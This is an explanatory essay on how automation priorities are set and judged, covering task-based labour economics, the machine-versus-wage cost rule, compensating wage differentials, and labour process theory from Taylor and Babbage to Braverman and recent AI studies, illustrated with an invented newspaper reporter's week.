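# Whose idea of valuable work decides what gets automated first

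## Who sets automation priorities, and four ways to value a task

An automation priority is the order in which people choose tasks for machines to take over. AI developers set part of that order by what they build, and firms set the rest by what they buy and use. The order results from many separate decisions, and nobody writes all of it down. Each decision rests on an idea, usually unspoken, of which work is worth keeping.

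OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes the artificial general intelligence it hopes to build as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, by the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), quotes that definition and argues that companies pursuing this goal are less likely to build tools that make workers more capable. The definition depends on what counts as "valuable", and there is more than one way to value a piece of work.

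### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most research on automation starts by dividing jobs into tasks, which are units of work that produce something, such as checking a source or drafting a quotation. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, distinguishes tasks from skills, the capabilities that workers bring to their tasks. Machines take over tasks, so a job can lose one and keep the others.

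He uses the airport to illustrate automation and augmentation. Machines at the check-in counter automate tasks that gate agents used to do, handing out boarding passes and assigning seats. Computers augment the same agents by helping them find a stranded passenger another flight in moments, though the agents still do the rebooking and are responsible for it.

Much work falls between the two. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) places tasks on a five-level scale of human involvement. At H1, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step work with software tools) handles the task alone. At H3, the agent and the person are equal partners, and at H5, the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. The paper treats H1 and H2 as suited to automation and H3 to H5 as suited to augmentation.

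The same model can augment a person's work or automate it. Anthropic, Claude's developer, classed 52% of a sample of Claude conversations from November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. These figures count conversations, though, and a person can hand over one request completely while remaining responsible for the task it belongs to.

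Most studies take their list of tasks from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that covers 923 occupations. Its current *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 tasks, each tied to exactly one occupation, and gives the number of job holders who supplied information on each task. A task counts as "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and averages at least 3.0 for importance.

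Autor uses this catalogue but is only moderately comfortable with it. It gives one description for everyone in an occupation, however differently they work, and a static picture of work that keeps changing. He also finds many of its rating scales vague and value-laden. The Department's contractors do update it, and the latest release O*NET describes has updated data for 208 occupations and new "emerging tasks" for 49. Still, anyone who relies on the catalogue can easily overlook a task it leaves out.

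Many people rely on O*NET, including researchers who use it to estimate exposure, a measure of how far current or near-term AI could do a task or greatly speed it up. Exposure does not show whether a firm will use AI that way, and Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* cautions that the scores depend on assumptions about how jobs break into tasks.

### The chain of decisions

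AI laboratories choose first, by deciding what to train a model on and which benchmarks to test it against. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems, and developers work towards high scores. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the leading companies have become good at building automation software and selling it to businesses, so making more of it is the easy next step.

Start-ups and their investors choose products. Many start-ups build on the big companies' platforms and hope to sell to them, so they have little reason to pursue tools those companies do not want.

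Firms then choose what to buy, and a machine that can do a task may still cost more than a person. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which had similar robots available in Japan and India but used them extensively in its Japanese car plants and far more sparingly in India, where wages were about a tenth as high.

Inside the firm, managers decide where a tool is used and what it is for. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two apps. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that gives custodial workers prompts and advice, such as which product removes a grease stain, and checks the finished job by camera. Flex is the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. The economists guess that the apps differ little in technology and attribute the contrast to intention. They say they cannot tell whether employers will end up using the assistant the way Amazon uses Flex.

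Workers choose last, and usually they can decide only whether to use the tool. Many do. By June 2024, almost 80% of US patent examiners had tried at least one AI search feature in their software. In a model by the economist Fahn, workers who can adopt AI on their own do so even where it eventually harms both them and their employer. If the firm needs their cooperation, resistance is strongest in good jobs, because there AI erodes the wage premium, the part of a worker's pay above what he or she could earn in the next best job.

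Buyers also influence developers, who build what they expect buyers to want, and a firm that would prefer a tool to help its staff cannot buy one that nobody has made. This makes it hard to infer anyone's preferences from the order in which tasks are automated. Acemoglu and colleagues believe that most effort is going into automation, but they call this an informal assessment and say that no authoritative estimates exist.

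### Four yardsticks

Anyone in the chain who prioritizes one task over another is using some measure of what tasks are worth. Four such measures cover most of the debate.

The simplest way to value a task is by its market price, which is the hours it takes times the wage of the person doing it. Some benchmark builders do this. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, $OneMillion-Bench, that prices each of its 400 tasks at the hours a senior expert would need times the market wage.

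This calculation is less reliable than it looks. Labour markets "price jobs, not tasks" (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026, *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*), so analysts have to estimate the price of a single task within a salaried job, because no one actually pays that price. The hours are also uncertain. O*NET records how often people do a task, and Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, can convert those frequencies into shares of working time only by assuming that every task in an occupation takes the same amount of time each time it is done.

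Pay is a poor guide to how useful a task is to others. School crossing guards in the United States earn around $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, though both keep people from being hit by vehicles. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to scarcity, since a guard needs one to three days of training, while a controller needs years of it and thousands of hours of apprenticeship. The two jobs may not be equally useful, because a controller's mistake can kill more people at once. Still, the comparison shows that a wage reflects how hard someone is to replace at least as much as how much good they do.

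A task's worth to the person doing it is what they get from it apart from pay, such as enjoyment, pride, or the company of other people. Market prices don't measure this directly, and the only way to find out is to ask. Two people in the same job can give opposite answers.

The fourth way to value a task is by the skill it uses and builds. People learn a trade largely by doing things slightly beyond their ability, so automating a task also removes a chance to practice. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) uses O*NET records to track the abilities, skills and knowledge that US jobs required between 2011 and 2025. It is harder to observe what a task teaches the person doing it.

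### A reporter's week

The table uses an invented example to show how much these measures can differ. A newspaper reporter works 40 hours a week at $30 an hour and has four tasks. Scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Task | Hours | Market price | Usefulness to others | Worth to the reporter | Skill used and built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 14 | $420 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Interviewing | 10 | $300 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
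| Fact checking | 9 | $270 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Transcribing | 7 | $210 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **First to automate** | | Writing | Interviewing | Fact checking | Transcribing |

A publisher who goes by price starts with writing, since that is where most of the wages go. (With one reporter on one wage, price ranks the tasks by hours and nothing else.)

Someone who cares about usefulness to readers would automate interviewing first, because more interviewing would do the most good. A machine that phoned every school district in the state might find facts that no newspaper had the staff to look for, though officials might not talk to it.

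If tasks are ranked by their worth to the reporter, fact checking is automated first, because this reporter likes hearing the interviews again and dreads the public records. That is plausible, since in the survey by Shao and colleagues, the duty that reporters most wanted to give to AI was checking reference materials. The survey drew its tasks from O*NET, whose list for reporters does not include transcribing, so it cannot show whether they would have wanted to hand that over even more.

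Skill points to transcribing, which uses the least of it and teaches the least.

Two people who rank tasks by the same measure can still disagree about which end of the ranking to automate first. The rankings by price and usefulness start with the highest-scoring task, while those by worth to the worker and skill start with the lowest. An editor who fears machine errors would reverse the usefulness ranking and start with transcribing, where a mistake harms readers least. An owner who wants to depend less on experienced staff would reverse the skill ranking and start with interviewing.

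Official ratings do not settle which tasks are most valuable. In O*NET's *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists*, checking reference materials and writing columns and scripts each score 85 for importance, and conducting taped interviews scores 83. Transcribing appears only as part of a broad activity, documenting and recording information, which also scores 85.

The four tasks also differ in how easily they can be separated from the rest of the job. Garicano and colleagues distinguish weak bundles, in which a machine can take over one task and leave the rest to a person, from strong bundles, in which the tasks cannot be reassigned separately. Transcribing is easy to separate, but interviewing and writing may not be if the reporter works out what the story is while asking the questions. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work without replacing the person, whichever measure of value is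 used to rank the tasks.

None of the people in this example has to state a theory of what work is worth. A laboratory that trains its model on article writing because reporters spend many hours on it has ranked tasks by market price, even if nobody there would defend that ranking. Tests also reflect unstated rankings. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable tasks, has a reporter's task in which the AI edits a story from a ready-made packet of sources. JobBench, which started from what workers said they would hand over, has one in which the AI must reconcile several years of water-quality records. Both tasks are fair samples of reporting, but working towards one will give a developer a different product than working towards the other.

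### Five positions and four questions

People who have thought about what should guide these choices fall roughly into five camps.

- Defenders of market prices hold that firms should automate whatever a machine does more cheaply than a person, because prices already reflect what people want and what it costs to provide.
- Critics of managerial control hold that managers automate in order to take knowledge and discretion away from workers, so the resulting order deserves no deference as a verdict on what work is worth.
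- Economists who want to steer technology hold that public policy should push invention towards tools that make workers' skills more valuable and towards new tasks for people to do.
- Advocates of meaningful work hold that machines should take the drudgery first and leave people the tasks they have reason to value for themselves.
- Advocates of worker voice hold that the people whose tasks are at stake should share in the decision, whichever order comes out of it.

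The camps disagree partly about values, which no study will resolve, but also about four questions that evidence can help answer.

Workers' preferences matter here. If workers are happy to give up the same tasks that firms find cheapest to automate, defenders of market prices and advocates of meaningful work have little to disagree about in practice. Developers' goals matter too, because workers' preferences have little effect if the people who choose the training data and tests never hear of them.

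The argument for letting market prices set automation priorities depends on firms choosing tasks by cost, or something close to it. If firms instead target tasks where workers earn a premium or are hard to supervise, critics of managerial control have a much stronger case, and so do economists who want to steer automation.

The last question is what changes when workers have a real say in automation. Perhaps they get different machines, or the same machines on better terms. If they get neither, the only argument for giving them a say is fairness.

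## The view that market prices should decide

Defenders of market prices would let firms decide what to automate first by comparing the cost of a machine with the cost of a person, as they already do. They think this leads to better priorities than any committee would choose.

### The cost rule

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, build their model of automation on this comparison, and an earlier growth model by the economist Joseph Zeira is a special case of theirs. Suppose a worker earns a wage W per hour and completes γ units of a task in that hour. Each unit costs the firm W/γ in labour. If a machine can produce a unit for R, the firm automates the task when

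R < W/γ

The rule applies only to tasks that a machine can already do. Among those, people keep the ones where they produce a lot per hour relative to their wage.

R has to include the cost of checking the machine's work, which Esposito and Zhang (2026) add to the rule in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. If reviewing and correcting the work takes a share v of the time the task used to take, the machine saves only 1 − v of the wage cost, and automating the task is worthwhile only if the machine's other costs are less than that saving.

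Take the reporter from the last section, who earns $30 an hour and works 50 weeks a year. The machine costs are hypothetical.

| | Transcribing one recorded hour | Checking one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter's time by hand | 3.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| **Cost by hand (W/γ)** | **$105** | **$15** |
| Computing | $1 | $0.50 |
| Reporter's time reviewing the result | 20 minutes, $10 | 20 minutes, $10 |
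| Installation | $2,000 a year over 100 recorded hours, $20 | $5,400 a year over 900 claims, $6 |
| **Cost by machine (R)** | **$31** | **$16.50** |
| Cheaper option | Machine | Reporter |

Computing costs almost nothing in either case. The publisher keeps the reporter on fact checking because reviewing a claim takes two thirds as long as checking it from scratch. Automation would therefore save only $5 of the reporter's time per claim, while its other costs come to $6.50. If ten reporters shared the system, installation would fall to 60 cents a claim and the total to $11.10, and the publisher would automate fact checking too.

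Automation often saves small firms less than it costs. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a bakery with five bakers on $48,000 each. Checking ingredients for spoilage is about 6% of their duties, so a camera system could save around $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain. The paper estimates that only 23% of the wages US firms pay for tasks computer vision could do are for tasks worth automating. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at about 11% for firms acting alone. Most of that saving came from partial automation, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. The share rises sharply when many firms use one system, and Li and colleagues expect it to be considerably larger once language models are included.

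Review can also stay expensive even when computing gets cheap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of a venture capitalist, who may not learn for years whether an investment was sound. Whoever approves a machine's choice of investment is responsible for it until then.

### Why disliked work should cost more

The rule doesn't account for how workers feel about a task. Its defenders answer that the wage already reflects this. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (Book I, Chapter X, reprinted by AdamSmithWorks) that wages "vary with the ease or hardship, the cleanliness or dirtiness" of the work. He explained that a tailor earns less than a weaver because his work is much easier. Economists call the extra pay for unpleasant work a compensating wage differential.

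Sherwin Rosen turned the idea into a formal model, which Mas (2025) reviews in *Non-Wage Amenities*. In the model, workers differ in what they mind about a job, firms differ in what it costs them to make work pleasant, and people choose the jobs that suit them. Mas illustrates the logic with his own office chair. If his employer buys a less comfortable chair that is $200 cheaper, it is because he would not give up $200 in pay for the better one.

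Suppose a hospital laundry needs people to fold clean sheets and to sort soiled ones. The same people can do either job, but they will fold for $20 an hour and sort only for $24. A machine can do an hour's worth of either job for $22. Using it would save $2 an hour on sorting and lose $2 an hour on folding, so the laundry buys it for sorting. The laundry therefore automates the job people like less first, without having to survey them.

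This is harder to apply inside a single job, because the publisher pays the reporter the same $30 an hour for writing as for the fact checking the reporter dreads. That dislike can affect the publisher's costs only through the pay for the whole job. If reporters would accept $29 an hour for a 40-hour week without fact checking, removing the fact checking is worth another $40 a week per reporter to the publisher.

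That example is awkward for anyone who wants automation to relieve workers of drudgery, because if the theory holds exactly, pay falls by as much as the job improves and the typical worker is no better off. Something like this happened in Germany, where Mas reports that the daily earnings of marginal part-time workers in bars and restaurants fell by 2.5% after a ban on indoor smoking.

### How far pay follows unpleasantness

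The argument holds only if workers can leave a bad job for another one, know what a job is like before they take it, and have employers competing for them. Where these conditions fail, the laundry may pay sorters $17 an hour because they can't find other work. The $22 machine then replaces neither the sorters nor the folders, who earn $20. If its price falls to $19, it replaces the folders first, and people are left with the foul job of sorting.

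So it matters whether pay rises with unpleasantness, and economists have had trouble finding out. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, describes persistent credibility problems in the estimates. The main difficulty is that productive firms tend to offer both higher pay and better conditions, so a simple comparison can make it look as if workers are paid extra to accept a benefit. Mas gives the example of working from home. Workers would give up about 8% of their pay for it on average, yet jobs that offer it pay about 10% more than otherwise similar jobs.

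Estimates of the extra pay for dangerous work are equally unstable. Mas describes a study by Lavetti and Schmutte, who had a complete record of workplace deaths in Brazil, which is better data than most researchers have. In a raw comparison, each extra yearly death per 1,000 workers was associated with about 16% lower pay. With controls for education, occupation and similar factors, it was associated with 32% higher pay. When they compared the same workers over time, the premium shrank to 4%, and in their preferred version, which also accounts for differences between employers, it was 19%.

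Newer methods do find a trade-off. The economist Alex Bell assumes that education and similar traits give workers access to better offers, not that equally educated workers can choose from the same jobs. His Equitable Growth column, *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers*, reports that under this approach workers appear to give up pay for safety, autonomy and regular schedules, whereas the usual methods often suggest that safer jobs pay more. Bell's *Pricing Job Amenities* (2026) also reproduces the results of an experiment that directly measured what workers would pay for better conditions.

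Humlum, Rasmussen and Rose asked 20,000 Danes who had changed jobs how much they would need to be paid to go back. In *Firm Premia and Match Effects in Pay vs. Amenities*, they find that a move to a job with 10% higher pay brings conditions worth 5% less to the worker. This supports Smith, but only 0.7% comes from differences between firms that affect everyone, and the rest depends on how a particular person fits a particular job. A firm deciding what to automate for its whole staff can therefore learn little from such a pay premium.

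The conditions also fail for risky jobs. If pay fully made up for the danger, people in these jobs would be as satisfied as anyone else. In Europe they are less satisfied, and *Measuring Job Risks When Hedonic Wage Models Do Not Do the Job* (2024) finds little evidence that they earn more. *Labor Market Tightness, Wage Inequality and Workplace Amenities* estimates that in Hungary, when unemployment falls by five percentage points and other work is easier to find, the extra pay for injury risk rises by 1.1%, about a fifth of what workers would give up to avoid the risk.

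A single number would be a poor summary of this evidence, because the estimates measure different things. But they point the same way on who benefits, since pay reflects the unpleasantness of work best for people with good alternatives. The defence of the cost rule is therefore weakest for the people who do the most unpleasant work.

### Gains for consumers and for workers elsewhere

Defenders also argue that buyers get the savings from automation, a claim that does not depend on wages reflecting workers' feelings. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, this happens because competition pushes the price of each task down to its lowest cost. If several newspapers compete for the same readers, the $74 saved on each recorded hour leads to cheaper subscriptions or more reporting.

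Cheaper production also raises demand for the tasks people still do, which pushes wages up. But people who lose a task crowd into the remaining ones, which pushes wages down. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the saving. A machine that cuts a $105 cost to $31 frees $74 to spend elsewhere, while one that cuts it to $104 displaces just as much labour and frees only $1.

A firm's saving can also overstate the gain to society. Suppose reporters earn $30 an hour but would produce only $24 an hour in their next best job. A machine that does an hour's work for $27 saves the publisher $3, but it uses $27 of resources to free labour worth $24. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that firms automate too much when wages exceed what labour is worth elsewhere.

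Defenders have some historical support. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about three in five US workers in 2018 had a job title that had come into use since 1940. Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new firms added an average of 2.78 million payroll jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million on net. The figures for new firms are weaker evidence than they look, because a firm can only add jobs, not lose them, in its first year, and firms start up for reasons other than computers. Esposito and Zhang find no link between industries' exposure to language models and their job gains or losses up to early 2026. Their model predicts this at the current stage, but the result would be the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

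### The argument from ignorance

Even someone who dislikes the order in which markets automate work might hesitate to override it, because people are bad at predicting what a technology will do. Acemoglu and Restrepo recall that in 1930 Keynes correctly predicted that incomes would rise but wrongly expected mass unemployment too. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that engines had replaced.

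In *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues against steering AI. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets led to new careers in financial analysis, and GPS helped create ride-hailing. AEI also cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that planners lack the local and current knowledge that businesses have. Following the economist Joshua Gans, it argues that policymakers should first show what the market misprices.

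These examples all turned out well and were picked after the fact, and firms did not foresee them either. The better argument is that a firm's mistakes do less damage than a regulator's. A laundry that buys the wrong machine loses its own money and can stop using it, while a bad regulation binds every laundry at once. This argument is weaker for AI laboratories, because a few of them decide what thousands of firms will be able to buy.

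AEI also expects higher productivity to raise wages eventually. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model allows for that, but also for automation that raises output and lowers wages.

### What prices leave out

**The wants of the rich count for more in a market.** A tool that spares a lawyer an hour of dull work may be worth $120 to a law firm, while one that spares a cleaner an hour of backbreaking work may be worth $15 to a cleaning company. If the two tools cost the same to develop, developers will build the lawyer's first, even if the cleaner's hour is much worse.

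Defenders reply that the problem is unequal income, which governments can tax and redistribute without interfering in the choice of machines. The cleaner might prefer the money anyway. This is a good reply where governments do redistribute, but elsewhere the order of automation follows existing incomes, and so do working conditions. Mas notes that in the United States in 2014, benefits made up more than twice as large a share of compensation near the top of the wage scale as near the bottom.

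**Unpaid work has no price.** If the reporter transcribes interviews at home on Sundays without pay, the publisher saves nothing by automating the transcription, so by this rule it should be left alone. The same goes for much of the work of caring for children or ageing parents. Benchmarks built around paid occupations, such as GDPval, miss unpaid work too. Firms can also cut costs by moving work to people they don't pay, as when an airline passenger types in the details that an agent used to enter.

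Defenders can point out that households buy washing machines, so unpaid work creates demand, and that an airline with frustrating kiosks may lose customers. Economists can also assign unpaid time a shadow price, an estimate of what it is worth to the person giving it up. Esposito and Zhang do this for company founders who work without a salary. But if the estimate is the wage a person could have earned instead, an hour the lawyer spends caring for a parent counts eight times as much as an hour the cleaner spends on the same care.

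**Winners need not compensate losers.** Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but the cost rule doesn't require them to do so. The gains are also likely to go to different people from those who lose. In Esposito and Zhang's data, industries more exposed to automation had already lost jobs at established firms by 1982, and the later gains at new firms are too uncertain to tell whether they made up for those losses. A teller who loses a job at 55 gets little from financial analysis jobs that open ten years later.

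Defenders reply that most people consume far more things than they produce, so someone who loses from one machine gains from many others. They also expect change to be slow enough for people to adapt. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that job losses from computer vision would be smaller than ordinary job turnover, though they studied only one kind of AI at 2024 costs. AEI wants the government to pay for training and strengthen safety nets. That would help, but the case for letting prices decide then rests partly on public programs that the market will not provide.

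## The view that automation serves managers' control

Labour process theorists, most of whom build on Karl Marx, study how managers organise and control work once they have hired people. They deny that a firm can buy work in known quantities. The cost rule implies that it can, because it compares the price of an hour's work with the price of a machine.

### What an employer buys

Marx distinguished labour power, a person's capacity to work, from labour, the work the person actually does. As Qin and Cheon (2026) explain in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, an employer pays for the capacity and then has to turn as much of it as possible into work. A publisher who pays a reporter for 40 hours may get four interviews or ten.

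Non-Marxists have noticed this too. Nichols (1980), in *Capital and Labour*, describes how the sociologist Baldamus read a boot and shoe trade agreement that bound employees to work to their "fullest capacity" and asked who could define that. If nobody can, the wage is undefined too, because neither side knows how much work the wage buys.

Early capitalists tried to avoid the problem by buying finished goods from people who worked at home or in subcontracted gangs. Braverman (1974) explains in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* that this failed because materials went missing, quality varied, and merchants could not change how people worked.

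Gathering workers in factories did not settle who controlled the pace of work. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management", found as a foreman at Midvale Steel that his machinists deliberately hid how fast they could work, because employers cut the rate per piece whenever output rose. Taylor admitted that he would have done the same in their place. He needed three years to make them speed up, during which they broke their machines in protest and he fined them for it.

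At Bethlehem Steel, men loaded 12½ tons of pig iron a day for $1.15. Taylor chose one of them and had a man with a watch tell him when to lift and when to rest. The worker then loaded 47½ tons a day for $1.85, which cut the labour cost of a ton from 9.2 cents to 3.9 cents without any new machine. Only about one in eight men in that gang could keep up the pace.

### Babbage's principle

Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early calculating machines, described another way to cut the cost of labour. A manufacturer who splits a job into parts can buy exactly the skill that each part needs. Someone who does the whole job must be able to do the hardest part, and the employer pays for that ability even while that person does the easiest. In *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), Babbage applies this reasoning to making a pound of pins. The best-paid worker, the man who coats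 the pins with tin, earns about 6 pence an hour.

| Step | Hours | Cost with the job split (pence) | Cost if the tinner does everything (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the heads | 4.00 | 5.00 | 24.00 |
| Putting the pins in paper | 2.13 | 3.20 | 12.79 |
| All other steps | 1.56 | 4.68 | 9.35 |
| **Total** | **7.69** | **12.87** | **46.14** |

Splitting the job cuts the labour cost by almost three quarters, even if the tinner worked as fast as the specialists. Most of the saving comes from fitting the heads, which takes more than half the time and women did for about a fifth of the tinner's pay.

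Babbage thought the principle applied equally to mental work. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables and organised the job like a pin factory. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight others turned them into numbers. Between 60 and 80 people then did nothing but add and subtract. Nine in ten of them knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. Babbage expected a calculating engine to replace all of the third group.

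Splitting a job can prepare it for a machine, but it also makes the machine harder to justify, because the machine then replaces lower-paid labor. A publisher who pays a typist $16 an hour to transcribe has less to gain from software than one who pays a reporter $30 an hour to do it.

Braverman regards Babbage's principle as the strongest force shaping work under capitalism. He argues that firms free their most skilled people from simple tasks and give everyone else only those, until some people's time is "infinitely valuable" and other people's is worth "almost nothing".

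### Did factories arise for control?

The economist Stephen Marglin argued in a 1974 article, "What Do Bosses Do?", that the minute division of labour owed more to the control it gave capitalists than to gains in efficiency that everyone shared. He disagreed with Babbage, who thought labour was divided because this made production cheaper. Marglin (1984) restates his claim in *Knowledge and Power*.

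*Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg, 1988) sets out Marglin's argument in two steps. Merchants first gave each household one part of the work and kept the buying and selling to themselves, so that no household could manage without them. They later moved workers into factories, where they could also dictate hours and pace. Marglin's best evidence is that some techniques, such as the spinning jenny, were used in both cottages and factories, so the machines cannot explain why factories arose.

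The economist Paul Samuelson had already asked why, if the boss contributes nothing, workers don't set up on their own and undersell him. Berg's partial answer is that debt tied many of them to one merchant. But this hold varied with the supply of labour. Framework knitters in the crowded East Midlands were badly exploited, while cotton workers in early Lancashire, where labour was scarcer, kept some power over the merchants.

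The historian David Landes replied to Marglin that cottage work was cheap, and that factories overcame this advantage only once they had powered machines. The economist Oliver Williamson credited the factory with savings on transport, stocks and quality control, which would have arisen whoever was in charge.

Berg argues that the water frame, the spinning machine most closely associated with the early factory, is evidence against Landes. It could be built small and turned by hand at home, but Richard Arkwright's partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which were profitable only in a water-powered mill. The owner's interests therefore decided how people used the technology. The case supports Marglin less well than it seems to, because Arkwright probably wanted to protect his licence income by stopping people from copying the patented machine at home, and the discipline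 of spinners was a side effect.

### Planning and doing

Braverman extended the argument to the twentieth century. He thought Taylor had stated openly what most managers now do routinely. They collect what workers know and turn it into rules. They then move the thinking into a planning department, which tells each worker what to do, how to do it and how long to take.

Frederick Taylor, a machinist by trade, took decisions about cutting metal away from machinists. A machinist cutting metal on a lathe had to weigh twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal and the shape of the tool. Taylor ran at least 30,000 tests over 26 years and condensed the results into a slide rule, and his machinists then had to follow instructions based on it. He wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments", and therefore cheaper, ran almost all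 the machines.

He thought workers were capable of such research, and he had no doubt that bricklayers had found the best methods of laying bricks many times in 4,000 years. But he complained that they kept the knowledge to themselves.

Braverman argues that separating the conception of work from its execution deskills workers. The separation also implies that planning is valuable and that carrying out the plan is a cost managers should push down.

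Labour process theorists reject ranking tasks by market price because managers can lower a task's price by redesigning it. An editor could, for example, write interview questions in advance and send a beginner to read them out. Interviewing, the reporter's most skilled task, would then be simple, badly paid work that a machine might do, and its low price would seem to prove that it had never been worth much. If these theorists are right, defenders of market prices cannot treat the price of a task as an independent measure of its value.

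### Control without a stopwatch

Braverman deliberately left out how workers feel about their work and how they resist. Later writers in the school restored both subjects, and Qin and Cheon summarise the main revisions.

Andrew Friedman argued that managers can use either Taylor's method, which he called direct control, or "responsible autonomy", which gives workers some freedom so that they use their initiative for the firm. A manager who depends on that initiative has a reason to leave decisions to workers even if a machine could make them.

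Richard Edwards distinguished control through a boss's personal authority, through machinery, and through company rules and career ladders. An assembly line, for example, sets the pace of work without a foreman's orders. Amazon's Flex app uses software to do much of what bosses once did in person.

Michael Burawoy asked why workers try as hard as they do. In the machine shop he studied, they treated the quotas for bonus pay as a game, which they called "making out", and got satisfaction from beating them. They worked hard without being forced to, and the firm profited.

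These revisions fit more workplaces than Braverman's account does, but they also make the theory harder to refute, because they count a firm as seeking control whether it strips its workers of skill (direct control) or trains and trusts them (responsible autonomy). The sociologist Paul Thompson accepts that firms must seek control but says this doesn't determine the form it takes, and that employers may well add skill to jobs. Carter objects in *Defending Marx and Braverman* that this leaves very little theory. He reads deskilling as a tendency that workers and circumstances can block, and Braverman did say that managers achieve it only within limits. But this reading is also hard to test unless someone says in advance what would block deskilling.

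### Who decides what counts as skill

Babbage assumed that pay measures skill. In his table, a man and a woman spend the same time tinning a pound of pins, but the man earns six shillings a day and the woman three. The man's part may have been harder, but pay alone can't show that.

Berg found that employers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sought out women and children for their nimble fingers, called the work unskilled and paid nothing extra for the dexterity. An overseer in a Birmingham press shop complained that girls who started at nine were less nimble than girls who started at seven.

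In *Brothers* (1983), the feminist sociologist Cynthia Cockburn studied the compositors who set type for London newspapers. These men had a well-paid craft, and their unions had long kept women out of it. When computers replaced molten metal, the men had to work at keyboards like those of female typists, whose work had never had the same standing. Cockburn concluded that skill is partly political, because it includes whatever a group of workers can persuade employers and other workers to recognise as skill.

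Braverman has this problem too, since his model of good work is the male craftsman. In *Introduction* (2026), which opens a journal issue on fifty years of his book, Anderson, Ling and Brophy describe a contribution by Renyi Hong that criticises the picture of craft as "skilled, white, and male". Anyone who wants to protect skilled tasks from automation has to ask whose work is not counted as skilled.

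### Know-how as data

Taylor had to watch workers, time them and fight them to learn what they knew. Mikamoto (2026) argues in *Real Subsumption and AI* that firms using AI can avoid this fight, because the work itself produces the data a system learns from. She takes her examples from Japan.

- Taxis with dashboard cameras record the time, the weather and the passengers they pick up. A system uses this to suggest where drivers should go next.
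- Nichirei, a frozen food company, has a system that learns from past production plans how to allocate staff, which experts used to do from experience.
- Kirin, a brewer, has a system that plans production using the know-how of its skilled brewers, who take a decade or more to train.

The taxi drivers fit her claim best, since they hand over their knowledge just by driving, though they also get something back, at least if they are new to the city. Kirin fits it badly because the company built its system by interviewing skilled workers in each factory. They could have refused, or withheld their best knowledge as Taylor's machinists did. Resistance may disappear once such a system is running and learns from its own records, but that is a weaker claim. Mikamoto relies mainly on news reports and a company announcement, and does not report how the workers reacted or what happened to their pay.

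Mikamoto's examples also depart from Braverman's account, in which managers take over the planning and workers only carry it out. At Nichirei and Kirin, AI took over planning. She infers that owners once needed managers to extract knowledge from workers and now need managers much less. She therefore doubts that it would be enough for workers to take control of such systems, since they would inherit knowledge that owners had already reshaped for profit.

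Other writers apply Braverman's ideas to work that he hardly discussed. In a commentary, Robert Ovetz argues that course software and generative AI move control of university teaching from lecturers to managers and help universities replace staff who strike. Anna Zoellner and Angus Dixon found that British makers of factual television have lost much of their say over the programmes they produce, and the workers compare the new system to a sausage factory. Their case shows that managers can separate planning from doing by reorganising people. Qin and Cheon suggest that designers build systems that give planning back to the people who do the work.

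### Skill, cost and profit

Many people in rich countries now do work that requires far more schooling than their great-grandparents' jobs did, which is hard to reconcile with a century of deskilling. As Carter explains, Braverman knew that office and technical jobs were growing and that employers wanted more qualifications. Braverman answered that managers were breaking up office work too, and that a certificate does not show how much skill a job uses.

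His defenders add that he was describing polarisation. Suppose five operators at skill level 2 and three planners at level 5 replace ten machinists at level 3. The average rises to 3.1, although most of the remaining jobs require less skill than the machinists' did. This reply works only while the planners are a minority, and professional and technical jobs now make up a large share of employment in rich countries. Deskilling may therefore describe many trades without describing work as a whole.

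Defenders of market prices also point out that firms compete on cost, so a manager who pays extra for control should lose business to one who doesn't. Braverman thinks this competition instead spreads control, because once Taylor's methods had sped up work in one firm, its rivals had to match the pace. Friedman and Edwards likewise say that managers seek control for profit, and that a wish to dominate people has little to do with it.

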